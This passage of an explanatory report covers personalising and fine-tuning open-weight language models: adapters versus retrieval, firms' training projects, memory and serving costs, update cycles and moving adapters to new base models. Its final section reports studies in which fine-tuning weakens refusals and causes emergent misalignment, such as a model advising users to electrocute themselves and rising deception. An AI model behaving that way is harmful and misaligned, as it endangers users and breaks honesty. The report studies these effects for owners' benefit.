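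The newest comparison favours adapters over retrieval more clearly. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) followed OPPU's procedure on six LaMP tasks, again with Llama-2-7B. Private adapters beat retrieval on five tasks, including film tags (61.9% to 55.2%), though the difference on tweets was negligible. Retrieval won on news categories, by 81.7% to 80.1%. The study did not test adapters and retrieval together.

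Sui and colleagues also examined how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. They found 32 directions of change that were common in one group of users' adapters. These directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, by a measure of the changes' size, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. Much of each adapter therefore seems to duplicate what other users' adapters contain.

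Their own method, LINEUP, stores that common part once, as a bank of 32 small corrections. A person's history and current request determine which four to use, and training for that person adjusts only eight numbers, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter. LINEUP had the best result on every measure. With a single past item to learn from, it sorted news correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a private adapter. This is a good design for a firm with many employees or customers, but an individual would need someone else to train and publish the shared bank.

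These experiments compared places to store a person's existing history, but none updated her adapter repeatedly as her habits changed. OpenClaw-RL did train as its users reacted, but with one user per model it only tied with the memory tools.

### Which kinds of knowledge suit which method

A single score for personalisation can hide differences between kinds of knowledge. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, measured style and facts separately. For style, Deng trained a Qwen3-4B adapter on stories by each of 50 authors and tested how well it predicted that author's other writing. On average, the adapters raised the probability of each token the author had written by about 60%, while retrieval raised it by about 6%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters had no advantage over retrieval.

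Deng tested facts by asking about things that 50 invented people had or hadn't mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. When the person had never mentioned the subject, retrieval correctly reported this 99.0% of the time. The adapter did so 8.7% of the time and usually made up an answer. Telling both models to admit when a subject hadn't come up raised the adapter's score to 53.3%. When a search returns nothing relevant, the model can infer that there is nothing to report, but an adapter gives it no such signal.

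Retrieval was also too cautious, giving the right answer for only 35.3% of the facts that people had mentioned. A system that always denied knowing anything would get a perfect score on the missing facts. Deng reports both 56.3% and 73.7% for the adapter on mentioned facts, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The failure with missing facts still matters in practice, because an assistant that invents an allergy or an exception to the expenses policy is worse than one that asks.

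Facts that change, or that someone may need to check, belong in notes or documents. Most deployed agents already keep their memory outside the weights, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Preferences that a person can state in a sentence also belong in notes, because a line of text is easier to change than an adapter. An adapter can still learn such preferences very well, as one did in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

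It is less clear whether procedures belong in weights or in written notes. Written rules helped the banking agents when a situation came up again, and GEPA quickly found instructions that worked for a single task. But the model often failed to apply a rule it had, and training on examples of the work might fix that. The Gmail experiment offers some support, since the small model couldn't complete any of the three-step chains before it trained on successful ones. Training is worth trying alongside the notes when a firm has many recorded successes and a reliable way to check the result.

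The case for adapters is strongest for habits of judgement that appear only across many decisions. In these experiments, the task most like the insurance adjuster's, with her 20,000 past claims, is predicting product ratings. In the 2024 OPPU experiment, each person had rated about 960 products on average, on a scale from one to five. Without personal data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.223. Retrieving one or two similar reviews reduced the error only to 0.214, while the adapter reduced it to 0.179. Using an adapter, a written profile and a retrieved review together gave the lowest error, 0.143. The adjuster's firm can cheaply test whether her payouts follow a similar pattern by holding back her last few hundred claims and comparing each method's predictions with her actual decisions.

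## What have firms found when training open-weight models on their own data?

Most of the experiments so far used small models and a few hours of training. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, spent about two years and $40 million on a larger attempt. In August 2024 it bought Safe Sign, a start-up founded by lawyers and AI researchers. Two years later it put a model called Thomson into CoCounsel, its AI product for lawyers, as Safe Sign's founder recounts in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026).

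The company first tried cheaper methods, starting with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer. The fine-tuned models got better at the tasks they were trained on and worse at others.

### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

Thomson is built from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token. In the company's technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe working with Imperial College London to change how the model answers questions on politically contested subjects. They then continued pre-training the resulting model, Snowdon.

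They selected a mixture of 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third was the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text written from those documents, and a third was general text, mathematics and code, included as replay. One synthetic document was a short lesson, with headings, questions and answers, written from a court opinion full of citations. Like EntiGraph's generated paragraphs, the synthetic text gives the model the same material in forms closer to how people will ask about it.

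Chen and colleagues expected continued pre-training to damage the model and tried three ways to limit the harm: LoRA, a lower learning rate and shorter training. All three protected the model's general abilities, but it learned correspondingly less about the law. After the later training stages, none of these versions beat a model trained without continued pre-training.

What worked was to train hard and then undo part of the change. If $W_0$ is the weights before continued pre-training and $W_1$ the weights after it, the merged model has

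$$W = W_0 + \alpha \, (W_1 - W_0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a weight that training had moved from 1 to 2 ends up at 1.3. In the two-weight model of forgetting, merging halfway between (1,1) and (3,1) gives (2,1), which leaves an error of 1 on both the old and the new example. The large model did better than this compromise. After the same later training, strongly trained and cautiously merged versions beat the version without continued pre-training on both legal and general tests.

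Chen and colleagues skipped a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because it quickly weakened the model's general abilities, even with broad replay data. They instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For some of the answers, the model reasoned without seeing the source document, while a critic that could read it gave the model one hint at a time. This kept the reasoning close to the model's own style, which is also the aim of self-distillation.

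The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model used Thomson Reuters' search tools to research legal questions and write reports with citations. Part of the reward depended on whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for. The share of claims with a supporting citation rose from about 47% to 65% during the first round of this training on a smaller version with 35 billion weights.

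### What did the training improve?

The table gives results from Chen and colleagues' tests. Factuality is the share of a research report's claims that its cited sources support, and completeness is the share of points on an expert's checklist that the report covers. All the models used the same research tools.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
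| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Legal research, factuality | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Legal research, completeness | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Snowdon's gain of five points on legal tests is a good result, enough to match a leading commercial model. Its 5.5-point rise in the overall average is less informative, because two of the 24 scores, political neutrality and long documents, account for about half of it. Most of the gain on both came before Snowdon was trained on any of the legal data. Without those two scores, the average rises by 2.9 points.

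The factuality scores matter most for judging whether the knowledge had to be in the weights. Kardos-Nyheim cites Thomson's 0.83 as its clearest advantage over leading commercial models, which scored 0.65 and 0.68. But those models could search only the open web, while Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's library of legal guidance. Given the same tools, the untrained Qwen model scored slightly higher than Thomson, so the advantage came from retrieval from those databases. Training did make the reports more complete, in tax and journalism as well as law.

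In a blind comparison on more than 3,000 tasks, attorney editors chose between answers from Thomson and from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. On legal tasks they preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons and the rival in 26% to 33%. The same caution applies here, because Thomson again had the licensed databases and its rivals had web search. Thomson also led on general questions, where the databases should matter less, but by smaller margins.

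Some abilities got worse. The decline in coding came mostly from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, on which the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. A robustness score also fell, from 66.7 to 60.3. A law firm would want to look closely at that drop, because the score includes tests of whether the model will draft an argument that relies on an overruled case when the user insists on it.

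### Where the $40 million went

Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000. It used 87,842 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, at about $5 per GPU-hour. By their figures, continued pre-training took 41% of those hours, reinforcement learning 58% and DPO 1%.

The whole project cost $40 million, about 89 times as much as that run. This covers staff, legal experts, outside partners and all the experiments behind the final recipe, including failed ones. Around 30 scientists and engineers worked on it, and the work took only three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B. Much of this spending won't recur, because the next version can reuse the data pipeline and the tests. The smaller version took 35,207 chip-hours, which would cost about $180,000 at the same price. Thomson Reuters has published its weights, so another firm could start from a model that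 already has some legal training.

However, Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the chief technology officer told Lorica. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, handle the rest. Thomson is used mainly for a feature that, according to Thomson Reuters, reviews up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions, which can mean a million answers in a single review. If Thomson saved one cent per answer compared with a commercial model, the project would pay for itself after 4,000 reviews of the maximum size, or 400 years for a firm that runs ten a year.

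### C3 AI's private programming language

C3 AI sells software for building business applications, and its developers write part of their code in the company's own language, the C3 AI Type System. Because the language is proprietary, commercial models have had little chance to learn it. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff, describes their attempts to work around this, and all the figures are their own.

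The test used 97 programming tasks, each an empty function with a description of what it should do, and checked the resulting code automatically. Commercial models with a single search of the documentation passed 11% of the tasks. The search found relevant pages but didn't measurably improve the results. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked as agents, with tools that gave them information about the platform, they passed 60% to 61% and took about two minutes per task. C3 AI's own model, Narwhal, which has 27 billion weights and runs on one GPU, passed 74% and took under a second per task.

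This is among the strongest published evidence from a company that training can beat retrieval. Like the models in the banking tests, the commercial models had trouble applying information they already had. But Narwhal's lead over the agents is about 13 tasks out of 97. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't report how the untrained base model scored, or how Narwhal would score with the agents' tools, so it's hard to tell how much of the 74% came from the training. Much of Narwhal's speed comes from answering in one go with a small model, which an untrained model of that size could also do. Two minutes is too slow for suggestions while a programmer types, but it would hardly matter for a job that runs overnight.

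Narwhal's training also had two main stages. The team first continued pre-training on the company's code. They then collected questions that Narwhal had answered badly in real use, wrote a rubric for correct answers, and trained Narwhal with GRPO, using another language model to score its attempts. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 65% to 83%. The pass rate on the programming tasks also rose by 6 to 8 points, although this stage used only questions and answers. The published scores don't quite fit together. Delgoshaie and colleagues say that "domain performance" levelled off at about 75% with continued pre-training alone, but the finished model scores 74% on the programming tasks after a further gain. The two figures may come from different tests.

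### Harvey and the price of commercial models

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, seems to have had a more urgent reason to change models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that what Harvey paid for AI models drove its gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026, which meant it spent $1.50 to deliver its service for each dollar of revenue. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China.

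It isn't clear how much Harvey's own training contributed. On the company's public benchmark for legal agents, Chen and colleagues measured 83.7% for Kimi K3 as released, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.7% for Thomson. Replacing a commercial model with an unmodified Kimi K3 might therefore have brought most of the saving, with slightly lower quality. A firm in the same position should try that first, since it takes days and needs no training data.

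### What the successful projects had in common

A company that trained a model for a year and then went back to a commercial one has little reason to publish its results. Thomson Reuters and C3 AI have more reason to, because they sell products that use their models. Whatever their projects have in common may also have been true of projects that failed. The best-documented failures occurred within the Thomson Reuters project, where LoRA, gentle continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning all gave disappointing results.

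With that caveat, both companies had material that barely appeared in the base model's training data. The benefit of training seems to depend heavily on how unfamiliar the material is. Only C3 AI and its customers write in its language, and a trained model scored 63 points higher than one given the documentation. Statutes and court opinions are largely public, so many were presumably in Qwen's training data, and the legal average rose by five points. An ordinary firm's expenses policy is also private, but it is short and written in plain English, so the firm can simply include it in the prompt.

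Both also had people who could define a good answer. Kardos-Nyheim describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on rubrics for hard research questions, where a good answer might need 15 components and a plausible but incomplete one might have only nine. Other lawyers taught the model which clauses clients care about. An indemnity is a major issue in most commercial contracts but seldom in a confidentiality agreement, and a model that flags it equally in both wastes a lawyer's time. This is close to the tacit knowledge that Nadella wants firms to put into weights. Thomson Reuters paid experts to make their judgement explicit rather than training on finished documents alone. Once a rubric is written down, a firm can also put it in a prompt.

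Experts disagree with one another, too. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal benchmark on which three experts scored the same answers. Their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on such scores learns an average that none of the experts holds. Delgoshaie and colleagues found that defining a correct answer was the hardest part of their reinforcement learning, and that vague criteria added too much noise for the model to learn.

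Private tests were as important as the training data. Thomson Reuters has 20, with more than 11,000 items written or checked by experts. It also ran small samples of public benchmarks throughout training to catch forgetting. Without both kinds of test, the company might have released one of its early LoRA models, which did well on the tasks it was meant to improve. C3 AI's 97 programming tasks are a more realistic example for a small firm to follow, and a team could write that many in a few weeks.

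Neither Thomson Reuters nor C3 AI updates its model's weights continually. Chen and colleagues use "Continual Learning" in their report's title to mean a sequence of training stages that preserve earlier abilities. Thomson Reuters keeps its released model fixed and says it does not train on customers' data. According to Kardos-Nyheim, the company has changed the base model many times, although Chen and colleagues expect later versions to build increasingly on the weights of earlier ones. C3 AI has built five generations of Narwhal, each on a stronger base model. Users influence Narwhal's weights only when the team turns their problem questions into training data for a new version.

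Cursor, which makes several releases a day, remains the exception. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) reports that Oumi, a Seattle start-up, began selling automated retraining on a model's production data in August 2026. Oumi's main example is a large American bank that used the platform to help modernise old code. That account comes from Oumi, and periodic retraining could work just as well for modernising a fixed body of code.

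## What does it take to keep an adapted model running and move it to a new base model?

A company like Thomson Reuters can rent as many chips as a training run needs, but for a small firm or a person at home, the first limit is usually memory. A GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, has its own fast memory, and training is reasonably fast only if that memory can hold the model and everything else the training software stores.

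### Memory for an 8-billion-weight model

Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the standard optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 4 for the weight itself, 4 for its gradient, and 8 for two running averages that set the size of its next step. For 8 billion weights, that comes to 128 GB. Red Hat (2026) also estimates that gradients take about as much memory as the weights, and the optimiser about twice as much.

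These figures leave out working memory, which mainly holds the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient. This memory grows with the length of the texts and the number processed at once.

With LoRA, the frozen weights need no gradients or averages, so they take up 2 bytes each, or 16 GB in total. The 44 million weights of a rank-16 adapter take up 16 bytes each, which adds 0.7 GB.

QLoRA reduces the 16 GB further by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits. The software divides the weights into small blocks, scales each block to a common range and rounds every weight to one of 16 allowed values. These values lie closest together near zero, where most weights are. QLoRA also compresses the scaling factors, which saves about 0.37 bits per weight according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026). The adapter stays at 16 bits. When a long text causes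 a spike in memory use, the software temporarily moves the optimiser's data to the computer's main memory. In the tests reported in *QLoRA* (2023), models trained this way did as well as models fine-tuned at 16 bits.

The table compares this arithmetic with two sets of figures that include working memory. Unsloth, which makes training software, lists the absolute minimum memory for each model size. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* gives measurements for Llama 3.1 8B with very small adapters.

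| Method | Without working memory | Unsloth's minimum | FinLoRA's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | not listed | not listed |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 16.7 GB | 22 GB | 30.9 GB |
| QLoRA, 4-bit base | 4.7 GB | 6 GB | 8.25 GB |

A gaming card with 8 GB of memory can just about train an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model if the training texts are short. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough for a 32-billion-weight model, which needs at least 26 GB with QLoRA. A 70-billion-weight model needs 41 GB, so its owner would have to use two cards or rent a bigger one. Training also works on AMD and Intel cards and on Macs, according to Unsloth.

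Renting a GPU for a training run this small is cheap. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, charged $0.78 an hour for an RTX 5090 in mid-November 2026. At that price, the 8.2-hour run that trained an adapter on four long software conversations would have cost $6.40.

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for this. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real user sessions. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the 4-bit version would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s before training began. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

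Anyone who trains at home is therefore adapting a model roughly a hundredth the size of the best one available for download. The small adapted model has to outperform a much stronger model that hasn't been adapted but is given good notes, and that may run on rented machines. C3 AI's model did this on an unfamiliar programming language, but it would be hard to do with an adapter for general office work.

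### How one server runs a thousand adapters

Merging an adapter into the base suits an owner who has only one. It works badly for a firm with an adapter for each employee, because every merged version is a full-sized model. The server can instead keep the adapter separate and add its contribution as it goes. For an input signal $x$,

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The first term uses the same large matrix $W$ for everyone, so the server can compute it for many employees' requests together, reading $W$ from memory once for the whole batch. It then computes the second term separately with each person's $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, the first term takes 16.8 million multiplications per token and the second takes 131,000.

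Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built *S-LoRA*, a server that stores all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. While one batch runs, it checks the queue and fetches the adapters for the next batch. Adapters and KV caches share one pool of GPU memory, divided into equal-sized pages so that adapters of different sizes don't leave unusable gaps.

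On one A100 GPU with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the server handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Adding adapters beyond about 100 hardly affects throughput, because only a limited number can be active at once. A server running a separate copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter merged into its weights, handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster when there was only one adapter.

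Punica, developed at the same time, splits the calculation in the same way, and Sheng and colleagues adapted some of its GPU code. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 adapted versions of Mistral 7B from one A100, loading each adapter when a request for it arrived. vLLM, a widely used serving program, had no adapter support when Sheng and colleagues tested it but has since added it. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that typical systems kept thousands of adapters per installation by late 2025. It also found that putting rank-8 and rank-128 adapters on the same server affects response times, so a firm may want to use the same rank for every adapter.

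Storage is easy to work out. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the firm needs room for one base model plus all the adapters. If 1,000 employees each have an 80 MB adapter on a 16 GB base, the total is

$$16 \text{ GB} + 1{,}000 \times 0.08 \text{ GB} = 96 \text{ GB}$$

A thousand full copies would take 16 TB. With adapters, the firm could keep every monthly version for a year in less than 1 TB.

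An adapter also uses little GPU memory compared with notes. It takes up 80 MB, the same as the KV cache of a 615-token memory file at 130 kilobytes per token. But the firm now has 1,000 slightly different models to test, and nobody can read answers from all of them. It could test a sample by hand and the rest automatically, or train fewer adapters, one per department.

### A safe update cycle

Owners who retrain periodically need a routine that catches a bad version before most employees have to use it. For the assistant that answers questions about expenses, it could look like this:

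1. **Collect.** The firm saves each correction with the original question, the source of the right answer and the date.
2. **Filter.** The finance manager checks the facts. She deletes examples that give the old 50-pound limit, except those about Leeds, where it still applies until January. She also sets some questions aside for testing, together with all their rewordings, so that the model can't pass by memorising them.
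3. **Train a candidate.** Training starts from the base model and uses the whole dataset, while employees continue to use the present version. The new limit goes into the memory file in the meantime.
4. **Test.** Some questions cover the new material, including applications such as whether a 70-pound dinner is within the limit. Others cover old abilities, such as arithmetic, following instructions and the tasks the assistant did well last month.
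5. **Release to a few people.** Five employees use the candidate for a week, and the firm compares their complaints and corrections with everyone else's.
6. **Keep the previous version.** The firm stores the old adapter with its base model, settings and training data. If the candidate turns out badly, it can switch back within minutes.

Average scores can hide damage in step 4. Suppose the old version answers 160 of 200 test questions correctly, and so does the candidate, but the candidate gets 12 of the old version's right answers wrong and makes up for them elsewhere. Employees who relied on those 12 answers will think the assistant has got worse. The negative flip rate measures this:

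$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{questions the old version got right}}$$

Here the proportion is 12/160, or 7.5%. The firm should read the 12 answers before deciding, because they may differ in importance. For example, one may be about tax and the rest about punctuation.

A small release can catch only common faults. If each of the five employees sends 20 requests a day for five days, the candidate handles 500 requests. A fault that affects one request in 100 will almost certainly appear. One that affects one in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing, and somebody still has to notice it. A small firm has much less traffic than Cursor, so it gains little from updating every five hours and would do better to update monthly.

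### Why an adapter doesn't fit the next base model

The cycle depends on the base model staying the same, but developers keep releasing better models, and an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

The two-weight model shows how reusing an old correction on a new base can go wrong. Its original weights were (1,1), and the weights that fit both the old and the new example were (3,−1), so the right correction was (+2,−2). If the developer releases an improved base with the weights (2,0), it still gives the right answer of 2 for the old input (1,1). For the new input (1,0) it also gives 2, which is closer to the target of 3 than the original base's answer of 1. Adding the old correction to the improved base produces (4,−2), which gives 4 for the new input and overshoots the target. The improved base needed a correction of only (+1,−1).

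Real adapters have the same problem. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters that learn one person's habits on a phone, using LaMP's film-tagging task. Adapters for 19 people were trained on Qwen3-4B and moved to a later release with the same architecture but different weights. They loaded without an error message, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. It fell for 18 of the 19 people, and the negative flip rate was 23%. This kind of update is risky for an owner who doesn't run tests, because no error message signals the problem.

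A bigger update can prevent the adapter from loading at all. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and 18 of those use a different kind of attention whose matrices have no counterparts in the old model. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. The architecture can change even when the version number changes only slightly. Kimi presents K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, but 问舟 reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers.

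Notes and documents carry over to a new base model, as the written rules did between Claude and Mistral in the banking tests, though prompts tuned closely to one model may need some revision. A firm needs to rebuild its document index only if it changes the embedding model used for search, which is separate from the model that answers.

### Moving the adaptation

The most direct way to carry an adaptation over is to reuse the change in the weights. If both bases have the same shapes, the owner can add the old change to the new base:

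$$W_{\text{new}} + (W_{\text{adapted}} - W_{\text{old}})$$

Both adapters and full fine-tunes can be moved to a new base model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with adapters by taking ones made for Llama 3.1 8B and applying them to the same model after further training on medical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news. On MMLU, the new base with the old adapter always did worse than the original adapted model but better than the new base alone.

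The old adapter is a useful starting point for training on the new base model. Xu and colleagues improve it by mixing in a compressed version of the change between the old and new base models. Their method tries 20 mixtures on 512 test examples and picks the best. Training then starts from that mixture, with a strong penalty for moving away from it that is later relaxed.

On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the full method, which starts from the old adapter and uses the search, reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, while a fresh adapter took 71 hours. Starting from the old adapter without the search took about four times as long as the full method. Final accuracy differed much less, averaging 88.8% over six tasks for a fresh adapter, 89.2% for one that started from the old adapter, and 89.9% for the full method.

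The speedup looks larger than most owners would get. The fresh adapter's final score on that task was 91.6%, so it was already improving slowly as it neared the 91% target. The training set had 393,000 examples, far more than an ordinary firm has. The researchers also simulated the base-model updates by training large adapters on public instruction data, so the "new" bases were much closer to the old ones than Qwen3.5 is to Qwen3. The time saved matters most to a provider with many adapters. Xu and colleagues calculate that retraining 2,000 adapters at 4 GPU-hours each takes 8,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the firm with 1,000 employees would need about three weeks to retrain its adapters on a server with eight GPUs.

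Methods that convert adapters between different architectures have to match the old model's weight matrices to the new model's. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this by aligning the main directions of the two sets of matrices, without training or data, and reports successful transfers between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *GRAFT* (2026) describes another approach, LoRA-X, which restricts the adapter from the start to directions that can be projected onto a compatible model. Chen and colleagues tested a different published mapping on an upgrade from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, and it performed badly. None of these methods is dependable enough to replace a test on the firm's own tasks.

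Distillation avoids the matching problem because it transfers behaviour instead of weights. In Heirloom, the old personalised model reads a person's past film descriptions and assigns a probability to each of 15 possible tags. The phone saves these probabilities, unloads the old model and trains an adapter on the new base to match them. The two models can have different vocabularies because the method compares tags rather than tokens. For free-text tasks, such as writing headlines, the new model trains on the old one's answers.

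With this method, film-tagging accuracy did not fall across three changes of model generation and ended within 1.7 points of retraining on the person's actual choices. For headlines, retraining on actual choices remained better. For a 4-billion-weight model, the move took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 phone and used 20% of its battery. If the phone had kept no past film descriptions, public or machine-written ones recovered much of the personalisation, but usually less than the real ones. Trans-LoRA, which *GRAFT* also describes, similarly uses the old adapted model as a teacher and generates its practice questions from a few examples.

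Distillation is a good option for an owner who has lost the original training data or promised to delete it. However, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes, a drawback because owners usually change the base model to get better answers.

The simpler course is to keep the training data and tests and retrain on the new base model, so the owner benefits from both the better base and the old examples. Chen and colleagues retrained on each person's saved choices for two Qwen upgrades, and the new models were 2.4 and 2.3 points more accurate than the old personalised ones.

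Owners should save examples as ordinary text, because token numbers change with the vocabulary. They should keep the questions separate from any answers the old model wrote. When an owner moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, any Qwen3 answers used as a substitute for replay are off-policy for the new base, so Qwen3.5 should answer those questions afresh. Expert corrections, scoring rubrics and programs that check answers carry over unchanged.

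### Nadella's test in practice

The test in Nadella's June 2026 essay is whether a firm can replace its base model without losing its expertise. In the film-tagging results, that depends on what the owner has saved. An owner who kept only an adapter that doesn't work on the new base would have to use a general film-tagging adapter instead, and accuracy would drop by 15.4 points on the smaller Qwen upgrade and 12.1 on the larger. Accuracy would not drop for an owner who also kept the old model and the film descriptions, and it would rise for one who had the original choices.

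A firm can test a promising new base model before it needs to switch. Without any training, it can give the model its existing notes and documents and run its private tests. Sometimes the new model will already do as well as the old one with its adapter, and the firm can retire the adapter. If a gap remains, the firm retrains on its saved data and tests again. The results show how much expertise carried over and how much the adapter was still contributing.

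On a podcast in November, Nadella advised firms to build private tests, make models easy to swap, and keep memory and permissions separate from the model, according to Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026). This advice fits the evidence here well, but it suggests that the weights are the most disposable part of the system. That seems to conflict with his January argument that a firm's knowledge belongs in the weights.

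His test also doesn't check whether a firm can leave the platform. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* points out that Microsoft is trying to keep companies tied to its Azure cloud and tools. A firm could swap one model for another inside Microsoft's Foundry, pass the test, and still be unable to leave Foundry. A stricter test would require the firm to rebuild its assistant on another provider's machines, using only the examples, notes and tests it can export.

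## Does repeated training weaken a model's safety behaviour?

A chat model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. An employee who asks the expenses assistant for a fake restaurant receipt should get a refusal, but that behaviour depends on the same weights that the firm's own training changes. Further training can weaken it, just as it can weaken arithmetic or general knowledge. It can also make the model less likely to tell the truth when a lie would please the user. The developer tested only the weights it released. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can check its customers' models after training, but a model on a firm's own server goes unchecked unless the firm tests it.

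Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety behaviour even when nobody intended it, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

### Three harmless updates in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured what happens when one update follows another. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete Python code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, using 5,000 examples per task and merging a new LoRA adapter each time. They did this in all six possible orders. After every update they gave the models 240 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Averaged over the six orders, the models answered this share of them:

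| | Before training | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |

Repeated training weakens refusals, but most of the loss came from the first update. A firm that restarts from the base model every month avoids the later losses but not the first. The order of training also mattered. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when it came first, while the sequences that ended with it finished at 47.7% on average. Gemma-2-9B started at 2.1% and ended at 8.5%. All three are older models.

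Part of the change was a general drop in refusals. Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous before it was trained, and 12.3% afterwards, a drop many owners would welcome.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests how harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. An insurer's fraud team might train a model to explain how people stage car accidents. If the model tends to refuse that question, training it to answer can also make it less likely to refuse questions it should refuse. The paper tested this with 100 ordinary questions, each rewritten in four ways. Llama-3.1-8B refused between 6% and 88% of the rewrites, depending on the version. The model was then trained to give the original harmless answers. Training on versions it had refused more often lowered its safety score more, while training on the original questions barely changed the score.

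Training on harmless data can strengthen a model's refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an ordinary LoRA run raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When 5% of the examples were openly harmful questions with answers, refusal rates fell to 4–6% in the models tested. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. An owner therefore can't tell from the subject of the data whether training will strengthen or weaken refusals.

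### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. This effect is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes behaviour broadly.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested for the effect in eight open-weight models, each trained with LoRA on 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured how often the models showed eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data, and scored the increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a model that went from 50% to 70% would score 0.4. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.31, while four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models scored about 0.2. The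 two newest models scored lowest, with 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen3.8-27B score may understate the effect, because the adapter reached the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.43 on deception alone, despite its low overall score.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also reports a drop in honesty. Llama-3.3-70B's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training on risky financial data. The only user of a model she owns may not care much about refusals, but she would care if the model became less honest.

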